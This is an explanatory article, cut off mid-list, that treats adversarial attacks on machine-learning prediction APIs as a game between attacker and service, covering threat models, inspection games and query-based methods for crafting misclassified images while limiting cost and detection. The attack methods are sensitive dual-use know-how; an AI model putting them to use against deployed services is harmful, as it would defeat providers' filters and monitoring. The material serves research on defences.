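# Adversarial examples as a game between an attacker and a machine-learning service

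## What is an adversarial example, and what does a prediction API reveal?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, changing the pixels in a photograph of a dog by amounts too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier change its label from "dog" to "cat". Researchers demonstrated this weakness in simple spam filters as early as 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general way to construct such inputs for neural networks, though both needed access to the model itself.

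Many commercial models are instead offered through machine learning as a service (MLaaS), in which a provider hosts the model and customers send it inputs through an application programming interface (API), usually for a fee per call. An attacker who signs up as a customer sees only the answers. The provider decides how much each answer contains, what to record and whom to ban, and the attacker can adjust to those decisions. Economists would call this a game, because the two parties have different aims and each one's best choice depends on what the other does.

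### The definition, and how to measure a small change

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and its 2025 edition is the closest thing the field has to an agreed vocabulary. That edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The attacker changes only the input and leaves the trained model alone. Corrupting the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. NIST calls making adversarial examples "evasion" and puts it in the taxonomy's branch for predictive models, such as classifiers. Attacks on chatbots and other generative models are in a separate branch.

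In symbols, let x be the original input, y its true label and F(x) the label the model returns. The attacker looks for a change δ that satisfies one of two conditions:

- untargeted: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and F(x + δ) ≠ y
- targeted: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and F(x + δ) = t, where t is a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the rules allow. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not the reverse. An attacker who wants a face-recognition system to admit them as a particular employee needs a targeted attack. For an attacker who wants a forbidden picture to pass a filter with two possible answers, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

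This definition assumes that the true label of x + δ is still y. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, states this assumption explicitly. It fails if ε is large enough, because an attacker could then repaint the dog as a cat, and the model would be right to label it a cat. The published evaluations also start from images that the model classifies correctly, since otherwise an attack could count as successful without changing the image.

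The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. *Back in Black* (2021), which compares attacks made without access to the model's internals, notes that two norms dominate the work on such attacks. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

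A picture of four grey pixels shows the difference between the L∞ and L2 sizes of a change. The brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 255, are 120 and 125 in the top row and 140 and 145 in the bottom row. A toy classifier adds the two left-hand pixels, subtracts the two right-hand ones, and outputs "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Here the result is 120 − 125 + 140 − 145 = −10, so the classifier correctly outputs "dog". If an attacker raises both left-hand pixels by 4 and lowers both right-hand pixels by 4, the result becomes +6 and the label changes to "cat". This change has an L∞ size of 4 and an L2 size of √(4 × 4²) = 8. If the attacker instead raises only the top-left pixel by 8, the L2 size is still 8, but the L∞ size is also 8, and the result is −2, so the label stays "dog".

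So two changes of equal size in one norm can differ in the other, and many small changes in the right directions can achieve what one larger change does not. The gap between the norms widens with the size of the picture. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 4 gives an L∞ size of 4 and an L2 size of about 1,552. A claim that an attack works "with a small perturbation" therefore means little unless it includes the norm and ε.

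A norm also only approximates what the attacker cares about, which is that nobody notices the change or that the altered input still works. The approximation is tolerable for photographs but can fail for other inputs. Modified malware has to keep functioning as malware, and a modified sentence has to keep its meaning. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that build in such constraints, because methods designed for images tend to produce malware or network traffic that could not exist.

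### One call, seen from both sides

For example, customers of Google's Cloud Vision service, which labels pictures, send an image encoded as text and name the feature they want, such as label detection. They can also specify how many results to return; the default is ten.

Each label comes back with a description and a score between 0 and 1. In Google Cloud's sample reply, the first label is "Street" with a score of 0.87294734 and the second is "Snapshot" with about 0.852. Because the scores run to eight decimal places, an alteration that leaves the top label in place can still visibly change its score, so the attacker can learn whether the alteration helped. The two scores add up to more than 1, so they cannot be shares of a single total. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) calls a list giving each class its probability the most common form of output, and an attack written for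 that form may need adapting before it works here.

The same service gives much coarser answers to other questions. Its SafeSearch feature rates how likely a picture is to contain adult or violent content, among other things, using five grades from "very unlikely" to "very likely", according to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* reference page. Google says it uses grades to keep results stable for customers when it upgrades the model. With only these grades to go on, someone trying to get a violent picture past the feature sees no change until the picture crosses from one grade into the next.

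Each call belongs to an account. Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Image Analysis*, which covers a comparable service, states that every request must carry a key or token that Microsoft checks against a subscription. For an ordinary online call, Google Cloud's *Data Usage FAQ* states that Google processes the image in memory and does not write it to disk, but temporarily logs metadata such as the time and size of the request, partly to combat abuse. Oracle's *Data Handling* describes nearly the same practice and lists billing as another purpose. Request times and sizes show how fast an account is sending images, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it has sent four thousand near-copies of one photograph, the pattern a query attack produces.

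Google Cloud charges per answer, counting each feature applied to each image as one billable unit. The first 1,000 units each month are free, and the rest are priced in tiers. *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists the rates for a related feature that matches pictures against a product catalogue: $4.50 per 1,000 images after the free allowance and $1.80 per 1,000 beyond five million.

### Levels of access

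An attacker's methods depend first on what the attacker can see. The table orders the cases from most information about the model to least. White-box access means full knowledge of the model. The other rows are all forms of black-box access. The middle three rows are forms of query access, in which the attacker can send inputs and see outputs.

| What the attacker sees | Kind of attack it permits |
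|---|---|
| The weights | White-box attack: calculate from the model itself how each pixel affects the output |
| The scores of all classes | Score-based attack: alter the input, watch the scores, keep what helps |
| The scores of the top few classes | Score-based attack, adapted to the missing scores |
| The top label alone | Label-only attack: find out by trial where the label flips |
| Nothing before the final input | Transfer attack: fool a substitute model and hope that the target errs in the same way |

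Label-only attacks are also called "decision-based", the term NIST uses, or "hard-label". The meaning of "white-box" has narrowed. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used it for an attacker with some information about the model or its training data, while the NIST taxonomy reserves it for full knowledge and calls partial knowledge "gray-box".

The bottom row describes a real situation. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who cannot query the victim's detector and gets one attempt. Such an attacker needs data or a model from elsewhere. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) assumes that a transfer attacker has the target's training data and trains the substitute on it, but more recent attackers often download a ready-made model. A score-based attack needs neither. The table ranks only what the target reveals, so Suya and colleagues add separate scales for how much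 data the attacker has and how closely that data resembles the target's. Some attacks also combine categories. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a software collection for comparing attacks, includes several that use a substitute model to reduce the number of queries to the target.

Researchers disagree about which row describes commercial services. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced an early label-only attack, argued that scores are unavailable in most real-world settings, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) still calls label-only access the most realistic case. Suya and colleagues think that most prediction APIs return scores for a few top classes. Google's documentation supports their view for label detection, but SafeSearch, with its five grades, is closer to the label-only row. A provider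 can set the level of access separately for each feature.

Of the 164 attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed, only one was designed for a service that returns just the top few scores. They built a second by adapting a strong attack that normally uses all the scores, and compared the two on targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries, where each reply contained the top label and its score. The new attack clearly beat the old one, but an existing label-only attack, which ignored the score, did better than the new attack over most of the range. Removing the score from the replies would therefore not have weakened the best attack in that test. In principle extra information cannot hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it, so the result shows that nobody had yet found a good use for that one score. This is a reason to be cautious about reading the table as a ranking of danger.

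### What each side wants, and how to compare attacks

The attacker wants to get one wrong answer cheaply and without being noticed, while the service wants to give honest customers correct answers at low cost. These aims are not exact opposites, because the service gains nothing from hindering attackers if honest customers suffer too. The service also has trouble telling the two apart, since each query in an attack is a valid picture sent with a valid key. The attacker can fail thousands of times and lose only the price of the queries, as long as the account stays open.

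Researchers compare attacks by three quantities: how often they succeed, how large a change they need and how many queries they use. The three trade off against one another, so a fair comparison fixes two and measures the third. Let Q be the query budget, the number of queries the attacker can afford or is allowed. Over N test images, each correctly classified at the start,

attack success rate = (number of images for which the attack finds a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that produces the wrong answer, using at most Q queries) ÷ N.

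Results are hard to compare when one of the budgets is left open. Suppose one attack fools 50 images out of 100 and another fools 95, and their successes take 200 and 600 queries on average. The first attack's average may be lower only because it failed on the difficult images. Counting how many images each attack has fooled after the same number of queries, such as 200 or 600, removes the ambiguity. Comparison is also difficult because some attacks do not work to a fixed ε. Many label-only attacks start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and then shrink its difference from the original, so researchers tend to report how small the difference is after a given number of queries.

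This explains why published query counts seem to contradict one another. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Suya and colleagues mention untargeted attacks that often succeed with fewer than 100 when the attacker sees all the scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* gives a figure of up to tens of thousands of very similar queries for label-only attacks. Each figure can be correct for its own combination of access, goal and ε, but none applies to black-box attacks in general. The differences matter because they determine whether the query budget constrains anyone. At the Product Search price, 1,000 queries would fall within the free monthly allowance and 50,000 would cost about $220, so the fee would limit many attackers less than the risk of drawing attention.

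Some attackers face no query limit. Suya and colleagues give the example of models that run on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that hides the weights but lets the attacker query the model without limit. The attacker is then limited by computing time instead. Suya and colleagues argue that comparisons of transfer attacks should also take time into account. Researchers usually allow each method the same number of optimisation steps, but when Suya's team allowed the same time instead, some of the faster methods could run for more steps and reached higher success rates.

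## How is the contest between attacker and service written as a game?

To write a contest as a game, a researcher has to specify the players, the actions open to each, what each knows when choosing, who moves first, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written summary of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) told researchers to define actions and costs for both sides. He added that many papers don't specify who moves first, and that papers on "black-box" attacks differ in how much access they allow.

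For a prediction API, the parts look roughly like this:

| | Attacker | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Send a query, change the input, stop, or never start | Choose a model, choose how much each answer contains, refuse to answer, inspect an account, close it |
| Information | The answers, plus whatever the service publishes | The queries and the account behind them, but not the customer's intentions |
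| Gains | The value of a wrong answer that gets through | Fees from customers who trust the answers |
| Costs | Query fees, computing time, the risk of losing the account | Wrong answers, false alarms, the running of the defence |

Honest customers are not players here, because they do not adapt to the defence. They enter through the service's payoffs.

In Goodfellow's game, the defender usually returns a class, but it can also return a confidence value or refuse to classify a manipulated input. He separates the defender's cost in the game from the loss function used to train a network. Engineers choose a loss partly because it is easy to differentiate, while the cost should measure how well the defender performs.

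The attacker's gain can come after the queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) describes attackers who copy a model through its API as reconnaissance for a later evasion attack. They keep the number of queries low, both to make a profit and to avoid notice.

### A spammer who pays for each word

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game of this kind for email spam. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points when a spam message gets past the filter and loses 1 for each word added to disguise it. The filter's owner gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message that gets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message blocked.

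Given these numbers, the spammer's best plan is to find the cheapest disguise that works, use it if it costs less than the 20 it would earn, and otherwise send the message unaltered. A perturbation budget is a special case of such a price list, in which changes up to ε cost nothing and larger changes have infinite cost.

Dalvi's team tried this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. With the false-alarm penalty at 10, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. Once the simulated spammer added words, the same filter missed all 481. The team's new filter checks whether an innocent-looking message could be a typical spam message disguised with as few changes as possible. It missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

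This recovery depends on generous assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the original filter completely, and the spammer believes that the filter's owner expects no attack. Each side also moves only once, so the new filter faced a disguise designed to beat the old one. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and proposed to study attackers who have to reverse-engineer the classifier. Such attackers are in a position much closer to that of an API customer.

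Dalvi's team also let the two sides keep taking turns. When the spammer could add words, the contest never settled, and the filter's results alternated between two values. The spammer filled messages with innocent-looking words, the filter began counting those words as signs of spam, the spammer dropped them, and the filter went back to counting them as signs of legitimate mail.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The alternating spammer and filter never reached one. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in a restricted version of their game, but they considered equilibria in general too hard to compute. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a classifier can label each one either way, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible classifiers. Checking for just five words gives 32 possible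 messages and about 4.3 billion classifiers. They also doubted that a player should follow an equilibrium strategy, since doing so assumes that the opponent plays optimally too.

### Who moves first

In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a choice first, and the other (the follower) responds knowing what it is. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argued that spam filtering is a Stackelberg game.

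Their argument starts from the conditions under which a Nash equilibrium is good advice for the filter's owner. The spammer must be rational and play the equilibrium too, there must be only one equilibrium, and the spammer must know nothing about the filter before writing the messages. A spammer who can send test messages and watch which ones arrive breaks the last condition. Brückner and Scheffer therefore make the filter's owner the leader, and solve the game backwards:

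- Given any filter w, the follower picks the altered messages D(w) that minimise the follower's own costs, including the cost of altering them.
- The leader picks the w that minimises the leader's costs, on the assumption that D(w) will be the reply.

If several replies are equally good for the follower, the leader prepares for the one that hurts the leader most.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old email from four collections and tested them on later email. They counted the comparisons in which one method did significantly better than another. Their best Stackelberg filter beat a standard one (a support vector machine) 69 times and lost 6 times. It won 48 and lost 9 against a Stackelberg filter that assumed a worst-case spammer, but won only 16 and lost 14 against a filter from a simultaneous-move game. The results therefore support modelling the spammer's own interests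 much more clearly than they support modelling the spammer as moving second. This is unsurprising, because the test messages were historical and their senders had never probed these filters, so they had no chance to use the advantage of moving second.

The model gives the follower the filter, so it leaves out how the follower would learn it, including the cost of queries and the risk of detection. It also treats all senders, honest and dishonest, as a single player. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) object that the model puts strong restrictions on the loss function and on the form of the attacker's costs, and that it does not fit yes-or-no features such as whether a word is present. Some of these restrictions exist because two-level problems like this are hard to solve. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) belongs to a line of work on solving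 them faster.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, apply the same distinction to adversarial examples. A query attacker can react to the model the defender has chosen, so they count it as a follower, like the white-box attacker. A transfer attacker has no access to the target until the final input, so they treat the two sides as moving simultaneously. Months may pass between training and attack, but in game theory the order of moves depends less on timing than on what each player knows.

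A query attacker is a follower with only partial knowledge, because the weights stay hidden. A transfer attacker moves simultaneously with the service only while it doesn't know the defence. If the service announces that it has hardened its model, the attacker can choose a substitute model to suit that defence, and becomes a follower without sending any queries. Fenaux and colleagues built their study around comparing these two situations.

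How hard the defender's job is depends heavily on who moves first. Goodfellow says that if the attacker commits first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, list several models in which the attacker moves first. Goodfellow considers the opposite order extremely difficult for the defender, and calls it the main reason the problem remains unsolved. More recent work on language models fits his view. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that published defences were much weaker against attackers who adapted to them.

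A service with an API can also respond during an attack, by changing its answers or closing the account. The service can still reasonably be called the leader if it commits to a rule, such as "close any account that sends 500 near-copies of one picture", and the attacker plans around that rule. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) uses this order for attacks that copy a model, with the service committing to a way of responding before the attacker chooses the queries. Other models, such as Adversarial Markov Games, let both sides keep adjusting from query to query.

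### The min-max objective

The formulation that most influenced practice has no queries in it at all. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to choose a model's weights θ by solving

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

L is the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on the input x + δ with true label y, and E is the average over inputs. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for the weights θ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker chooses δ after the defender has fixed θ. The formula therefore describes a Stackelberg game in which the defender leads and the attacker follows with full knowledge of the model.

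The toy classifier for four grey pixels illustrates the inner problem. It gave the dog picture a score of −10, where a positive score means "cat". If the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the worst change raises both left-hand pixels by ε and lowers both right-hand ones by ε, which adds 4ε to the score. The attacker therefore can't turn this picture into a "cat" unless ε is greater than 2.5.

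Nobody has such a shortcut for a neural network. Mądry's team approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the picture back inside the budget if it has left. Adversarial training alternates between this search and ordinary weight updates, so the model learns from attacks on its current version.

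The objective is attractive because if the loss is small for every allowed δ, no attack within the budget can succeed, whether the attacker has the weights, the scores or only the top label. This guarantee holds only to the extent that training achieves that small loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the team's 2017 model classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% under transfer attacks. These are early results, but they show how far training can fall short of the objective.

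The formula also leaves out most of what an API provider decides. In it, queries are free, nobody gets banned, and the model cannot refuse to answer. The attacker alters every input, so accuracy on unaltered inputs has no separate weight. The limit on δ is also partly a convention. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, observes that work on computer security tended to measure changes with different norms from work on images, and attributes this to research habits more than to analysis of the threat. Goodfellow calls the norm-limited contest a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but is not a model of real security.

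Goodfellow also gives a way to include accuracy on clean inputs. Defences of this type usually reduce that accuracy somewhat, so a defence is worth having only if attacks are common enough. For one defended image classifier, he calculated that it beat the undefended model only if at least about 7.1% of inputs were adversarial, counting all errors as equally bad. He warned that a better attack could change the comparison, since measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack. The calculation also assumes that the share of attacks stays the same whichever model the service deploys, which Goodfellow doubted because weak models may attract more attacks. Without that assumption, the game has to be solved for the share of attacks as well.

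### Are the two sides' interests opposite?

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Fenaux and colleagues use this form, with the model's accuracy under attack as the defender's payoff and one minus that accuracy as the attacker's. The payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change either player's best strategy. The min-max objective is also zero-sum, since the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower.

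Researchers disagree about how much harm this simplification does. Brückner and Scheffer think it makes the defender too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit, which is not the same as wanting the filter to perform badly. Zhou and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, classifiers trained against attackers with almost unlimited freedom became less accurate when the real attacks were mild. Vorobeychik defends the simplification. He accepts that maximum error is only a stand-in for what attackers want, but argues that using it has been an effective way to make progress. He also argues that adversarial training can use attacks from any model of the attacker, including one that learns to mimic human behaviour.

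Vorobeychik's defence is persuasive for choosing a model's weights, because training against a harsh opponent is useful. It does not carry over to a service's decisions about accounts, prices and inspections, which depend on terms that a zero-sum payoff omits.

False alarms are the clearest case, because a service that closes an honest customer's account loses the customer and no attacker gains anything. Work on model copying also builds concern for honest customers into its objectives. *MISLEADER* (2025), for instance, requires a defended model to remain useful on ordinary inputs while degrading any copy that an attacker trains from its answers.

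Query fees upset the balance less directly. A fee on its own is a transfer, because the service receives what the attacker pays. But the service spends part of the fee on computing the answer, and a wrong answer may harm someone else, such as a website that rents the service's image filter. An attacker can also spend money that never reaches the service. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about pictures, using 121 queries per image. On three commercial models, those queries cost about $0.15 to $0.21 in fees per image. A variant sends them to a model on the attacker's own machine, so the attacker pays for computing instead. Fees matter more for attacks that need many queries. *From Head to Tail* (2025), which covers attacks that reconstruct faces from a recognition model, gives a price of at least $0.001 per call, so an older attack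 with 80,000 queries would cost at least $80.

The attacker can also choose not to attack. When the service inspects an account and catches an attack, it has spent resources on the inspection, and the attacker has spent resources on a failed attack. Both would have done better with no attack and no inspection. In a zero-sum game, two players can never both prefer one outcome to another, so the option not to attack is enough to make this game non-zero-sum.

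### Adding false alarms

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, put false alarms into the payoffs. In their game, a customer is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an honest user whose behaviour follows a known pattern. The attacker chooses how aggressively to attack, and the defender chooses which behaviour to flag. The payoffs are

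attacker: R, minus c_d if flagged

defender: −(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (share of honest customers flagged)

where R is the reward from the attack, c_d the cost of detection to the attacker and c_fa the cost of one false alarm. The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of honest customers per attacker.

In their main numerical example, the attacker can strike a target up to 100 times, earns 1 per strike, and loses 120 if detected. The service loses 140 for each false alarm, and one customer in five is an attacker. A fixed threshold would fail because if the service flagged everyone with 40 or more strikes, for example, the attacker would stop at 39. Dritsoula's team show that the service should instead draw its threshold at random, with a fixed probability for each possible value. This is called a mixed strategy.

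The defender's threshold probabilities must make the attacker indifferent to one more strike. An extra strike earns the attacker 1, so it must also raise the expected penalty by 1. Since the penalty for detection is 120, each extra strike must raise the chance of detection by 1/120, and the defender gives that probability to each threshold in the interior of the range it uses. The attacker imitates honest customers. Where detection is uncertain, the attacker chooses each level of activity 4 × 140/120, or about 4.7, times as often as honest customers do. At that ratio, the defender's expected gain from catching attackers at a given level equals its expected loss from false alarms there.

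False alarms make this game non-zero-sum. However, the defender's loss from them does not depend on what the attacker does, and the remaining payoffs are exact opposites, so Dritsoula's team could find the equilibria by solving a related zero-sum game. This relies on assuming that the attacker's loss from detection equals the defender's gain, and that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. The team consider the second assumption reasonable for a malicious app that has already earned money by the time the store removes it, but wrong for spam, where a blocked message earns nothing. A query attack that the service stops before it finds an adversarial example resembles the blocked spam. The model also has each side move only once. It fixes p in advance, so a better defence never reduces the number of attackers.

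### An illustrative inspection game

Dritsoula and colleagues compare their model to the inspection game, a classic contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. A small version, with numbers invented for illustration, shows what happens when the attacker can choose not to attack. Any attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 20, and an attack that the service does not see raises it by 100. Inspecting an account always stops an attack but lowers the service's payoff by 10, which includes the annoyance to honest customers. An unseen attack lowers the service's payoff by 200.

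| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Service inspects | service −10, attacker −20 | service −10, attacker 0 |
| Service does not inspect | service −200, attacker +80 | service 0, attacker 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the service never inspects, the attacker gains by attacking. If the attacker always attacks, the service should inspect. If the service always inspects, the attacker should stay away, and then inspection wastes money. Players who kept reacting to each other's last move would repeat this cycle forever, much as Dalvi's spammer and filter did.

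The equilibrium is in mixed strategies. The service inspects with probability q, and the attacker attacks with probability a. A player will randomise between two actions only if they have the same expected payoff, because otherwise it would always choose the better one.

The attacker gets 0 by staying away and 100 × (1 − q) − 20 by attacking. These are equal when 1 − q = 0.2, so q = 80%.

The service loses 10 by inspecting and an average of 200 × a by not inspecting. These losses are equal when a = 10/200 = 5%.

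So the service inspects 80% of the time and the attacker attacks 5% of the time. The 5% can describe either a single attacker who chooses at random or the share of potential attackers who decide to attack.

Only the attacker's payoffs (100 and 20) entered the calculation of the inspection rate, and only the service's payoffs (10 and 200) entered the calculation of the attack rate. Changing one number at a time makes this visible:

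| Change | Inspection rate | Attack rate | Service's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% | 10 |
| An attack costs the attacker 40 | 60% | 5% | 10 |
| An unseen attack is worth 200 to the attacker | 90% | 5% | 10 |
| An unseen attack costs the service 400 | 80% | 2.5% | 10 |
| An inspection costs the service 5 | 80% | 2.5% | 5 |

Doubling the attacker's costs does not reduce attacks, because the service responds by inspecting less until attacking is as attractive as before. Lowering the cost of inspection does reduce attacks, because inspection is then worthwhile even when attacks are rarer. The result is hard for a real service to apply, because it can estimate its own costs but has to set its inspection rate by what a successful attack is worth to the attacker.

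The result changes if the service moves first. If it can publicly commit to inspecting 81% of accounts, chosen at random and in secret, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is 100 × 0.19 − 20 = −1. The attacker therefore stays away, and the service's average cost is 8.10 instead of 10. Under commitment, a higher cost of attack does help the service: if an attack costs 40, inspecting 61% of accounts is enough, at an average cost of 6.10. But once the attacker stays away, the service could save the whole cost by secretly not inspecting, so the announcement deters only an attacker who has reason to believe it.

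The example also assumes that inspection never fails. If an inspection catches only 70% of attacks, an attacker whom the service always inspects still earns 100 × 0.3 − 20 = 10 on average, so no inspection rate deters the attacker. The service should still inspect every account, because this reduces its average loss per attack from 200 to 10 + 0.3 × 200 = 70. With these payoffs, inspections must catch at least 80% of attacks to deter the attacker.

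## How can an attacker find an adversarial example from the answers alone?

A customer of a prediction API has to find an adversarial example by sending altered pictures and comparing the answers, whereas Dalvi's spammer already knew the filter. The number of queries needed depends on the method and on how much information each answer contains.

### Measuring slopes with finite differences

An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient of the loss. The gradient lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The attacker then raises the values with positive slopes and lowers those with negative slopes. An attacker who sees only scores can measure the same slopes by finite differences, nudging one value up, then down, and comparing the two answers:

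slope for value i ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] ÷ 2h

Here eᵢ changes value i by 1 and leaves the other values unchanged, and h is a small number. The toy classifier for four grey pixels gave the dog picture a score of −10, where a positive score means "cat". Raising the top-left pixel by 1 gives −9 and lowering it by 1 gives −11, so its slope is 1. After eight queries, two per pixel, the attacker knows that the slope is 1 for both left-hand pixels and −1 for both right-hand pixels. Raising the left-hand pixels and lowering the right-hand ones therefore moves the score towards "cat".

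An attacker needs 2d queries to measure one gradient for a picture with d values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and so requires 6,144 queries, while one of 224 by 224 pixels requires 301,056. In a neural network the gradient also changes as the picture changes, so the attacker has to measure it again after each step.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences practical by measuring only part of the gradient at a time. The attack picks 128 values, measures their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts those values and picks again. On large pictures, it also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the picture, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. If the coarse pattern is not enough, the attack moves to finer ones and concentrates on the regions that have already changed most.

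The attack measured slopes on the logarithms of the scores because a trained network often gives almost the whole score to one label, and changes in the tiny scores of other labels are easier to follow on a logarithmic scale. In one test, the model gave a picture of a bagel a score of 97% for "bagel" and 0.0006% for "grand piano". The attack first got the model to label the picture a grand piano in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, which would cost about $17,500 at the Product Search price.

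Chen and colleagues chose the bagel because it was difficult. Their untargeted attacks succeeded on 88.9% of 150 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, using at most 384,000 queries per photograph. They also nudged pixel values by only 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so an attacker could not use one to send such a small change to an API.

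### Testing all the pixels at once

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, estimated the gradient by changing every pixel in every query. Their estimate is

gradient ≈ (1/nσ) × Σ uᵢ L(x + σuᵢ)

where each uᵢ is a pattern of random noise the size of the picture, σ sets the strength of the noise, and n is the number of queries. They used each pattern twice, once added to the picture and once subtracted. If adding a pattern raises the loss, the pattern enters the average with a positive weight. If adding it lowers the loss, the weight is negative.

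Suppose the pattern raises the toy picture's top-left pixel by 1 and lowers the other three by 1. Adding the pattern gives a score of −8 and subtracting it gives −12, so the slope along the pattern is 2. Multiplying the pattern by 2 gives an estimate of 2, −2, −2, −2. After two queries, the attacker has the right direction for three of the four pixels and the wrong one for the bottom-left pixel. Other patterns give estimates with different errors, and averaging the estimates reduces those errors.

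The attacker needs fewer queries if it accepts a rough estimate of the gradient. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient measures how well their directions agree. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. With Gaussian noise, n pairs of queries on a picture with d values give a cosine of about √(n/(n + d)). For a picture with 3,072 values, 31 pairs (62 queries) give a cosine of about 0.1. The attacker can still step along this poor estimate and then estimate again. Over many steps the useful parts add up, while the errors partly cancel. Each step also changes every pixel, which an L∞ budget permits.

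Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 pictures from each of two collections, choosing a wrong label at random for each target. They allowed an L∞ change of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of the small CIFAR-10 pictures with a mean of 4,910 queries, and on 99.2% of the ImageNet pictures with a mean of 24,780. The ImageNet model took pictures of the same size as the model in the bagel test did, so finite differences would need 536,406 queries for a single gradient. The average attack on ImageNet used less than 5% of that number.

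Ilyas's team reported needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods. Part of the reduction came from stopping at the first success within a set limit on the size of the change, whereas Chen's team kept searching for the smallest possible change after an attack had succeeded.

When a service returns scores for only the top few labels, the attacker's target label is usually not among them at the start. Ilyas's team therefore started from a picture of the target class and gradually changed it to resemble the original photograph, while keeping the target among the ten labels with visible scores. With this restriction, the attack's success rate on ImageNet fell only to 95.5%, but the mean number of queries rose to 104,342.

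An attacker can also find an adversarial example without estimating the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) uses random search. The attacker changes the colour of a randomly placed square, sends the picture, and keeps the change if the scores move in the right direction. Each trial takes one query, and the attacker can use the result immediately.

In the toy picture, suppose the attacker changes whole columns by 4. Raising the left column brings the score from −10 to −2, so the attacker keeps that change. Raising the right column would bring the score back to −10, so the attacker discards that change. Lowering the right column brings the score to +6, and the label becomes "cat" after three queries. This example favours the attacker because the columns happen to match the way the classifier works. Changing random squares gives the attacker a similar but smaller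 advantage against real image classifiers, because neighbouring pixels often have similar slopes and a square changes many of them together.

### When only the label comes back

All these methods fail if the service returns only the top label. The toy classifier would return "dog" after every small change to the original picture, so every measured slope would be zero. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where a slight change to the picture can switch the label.

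This is why label-only attacks usually start, as *BlackboxBench* notes, on the far side of the boundary. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Find any picture that gets the wrong label, such as a photograph of something else.
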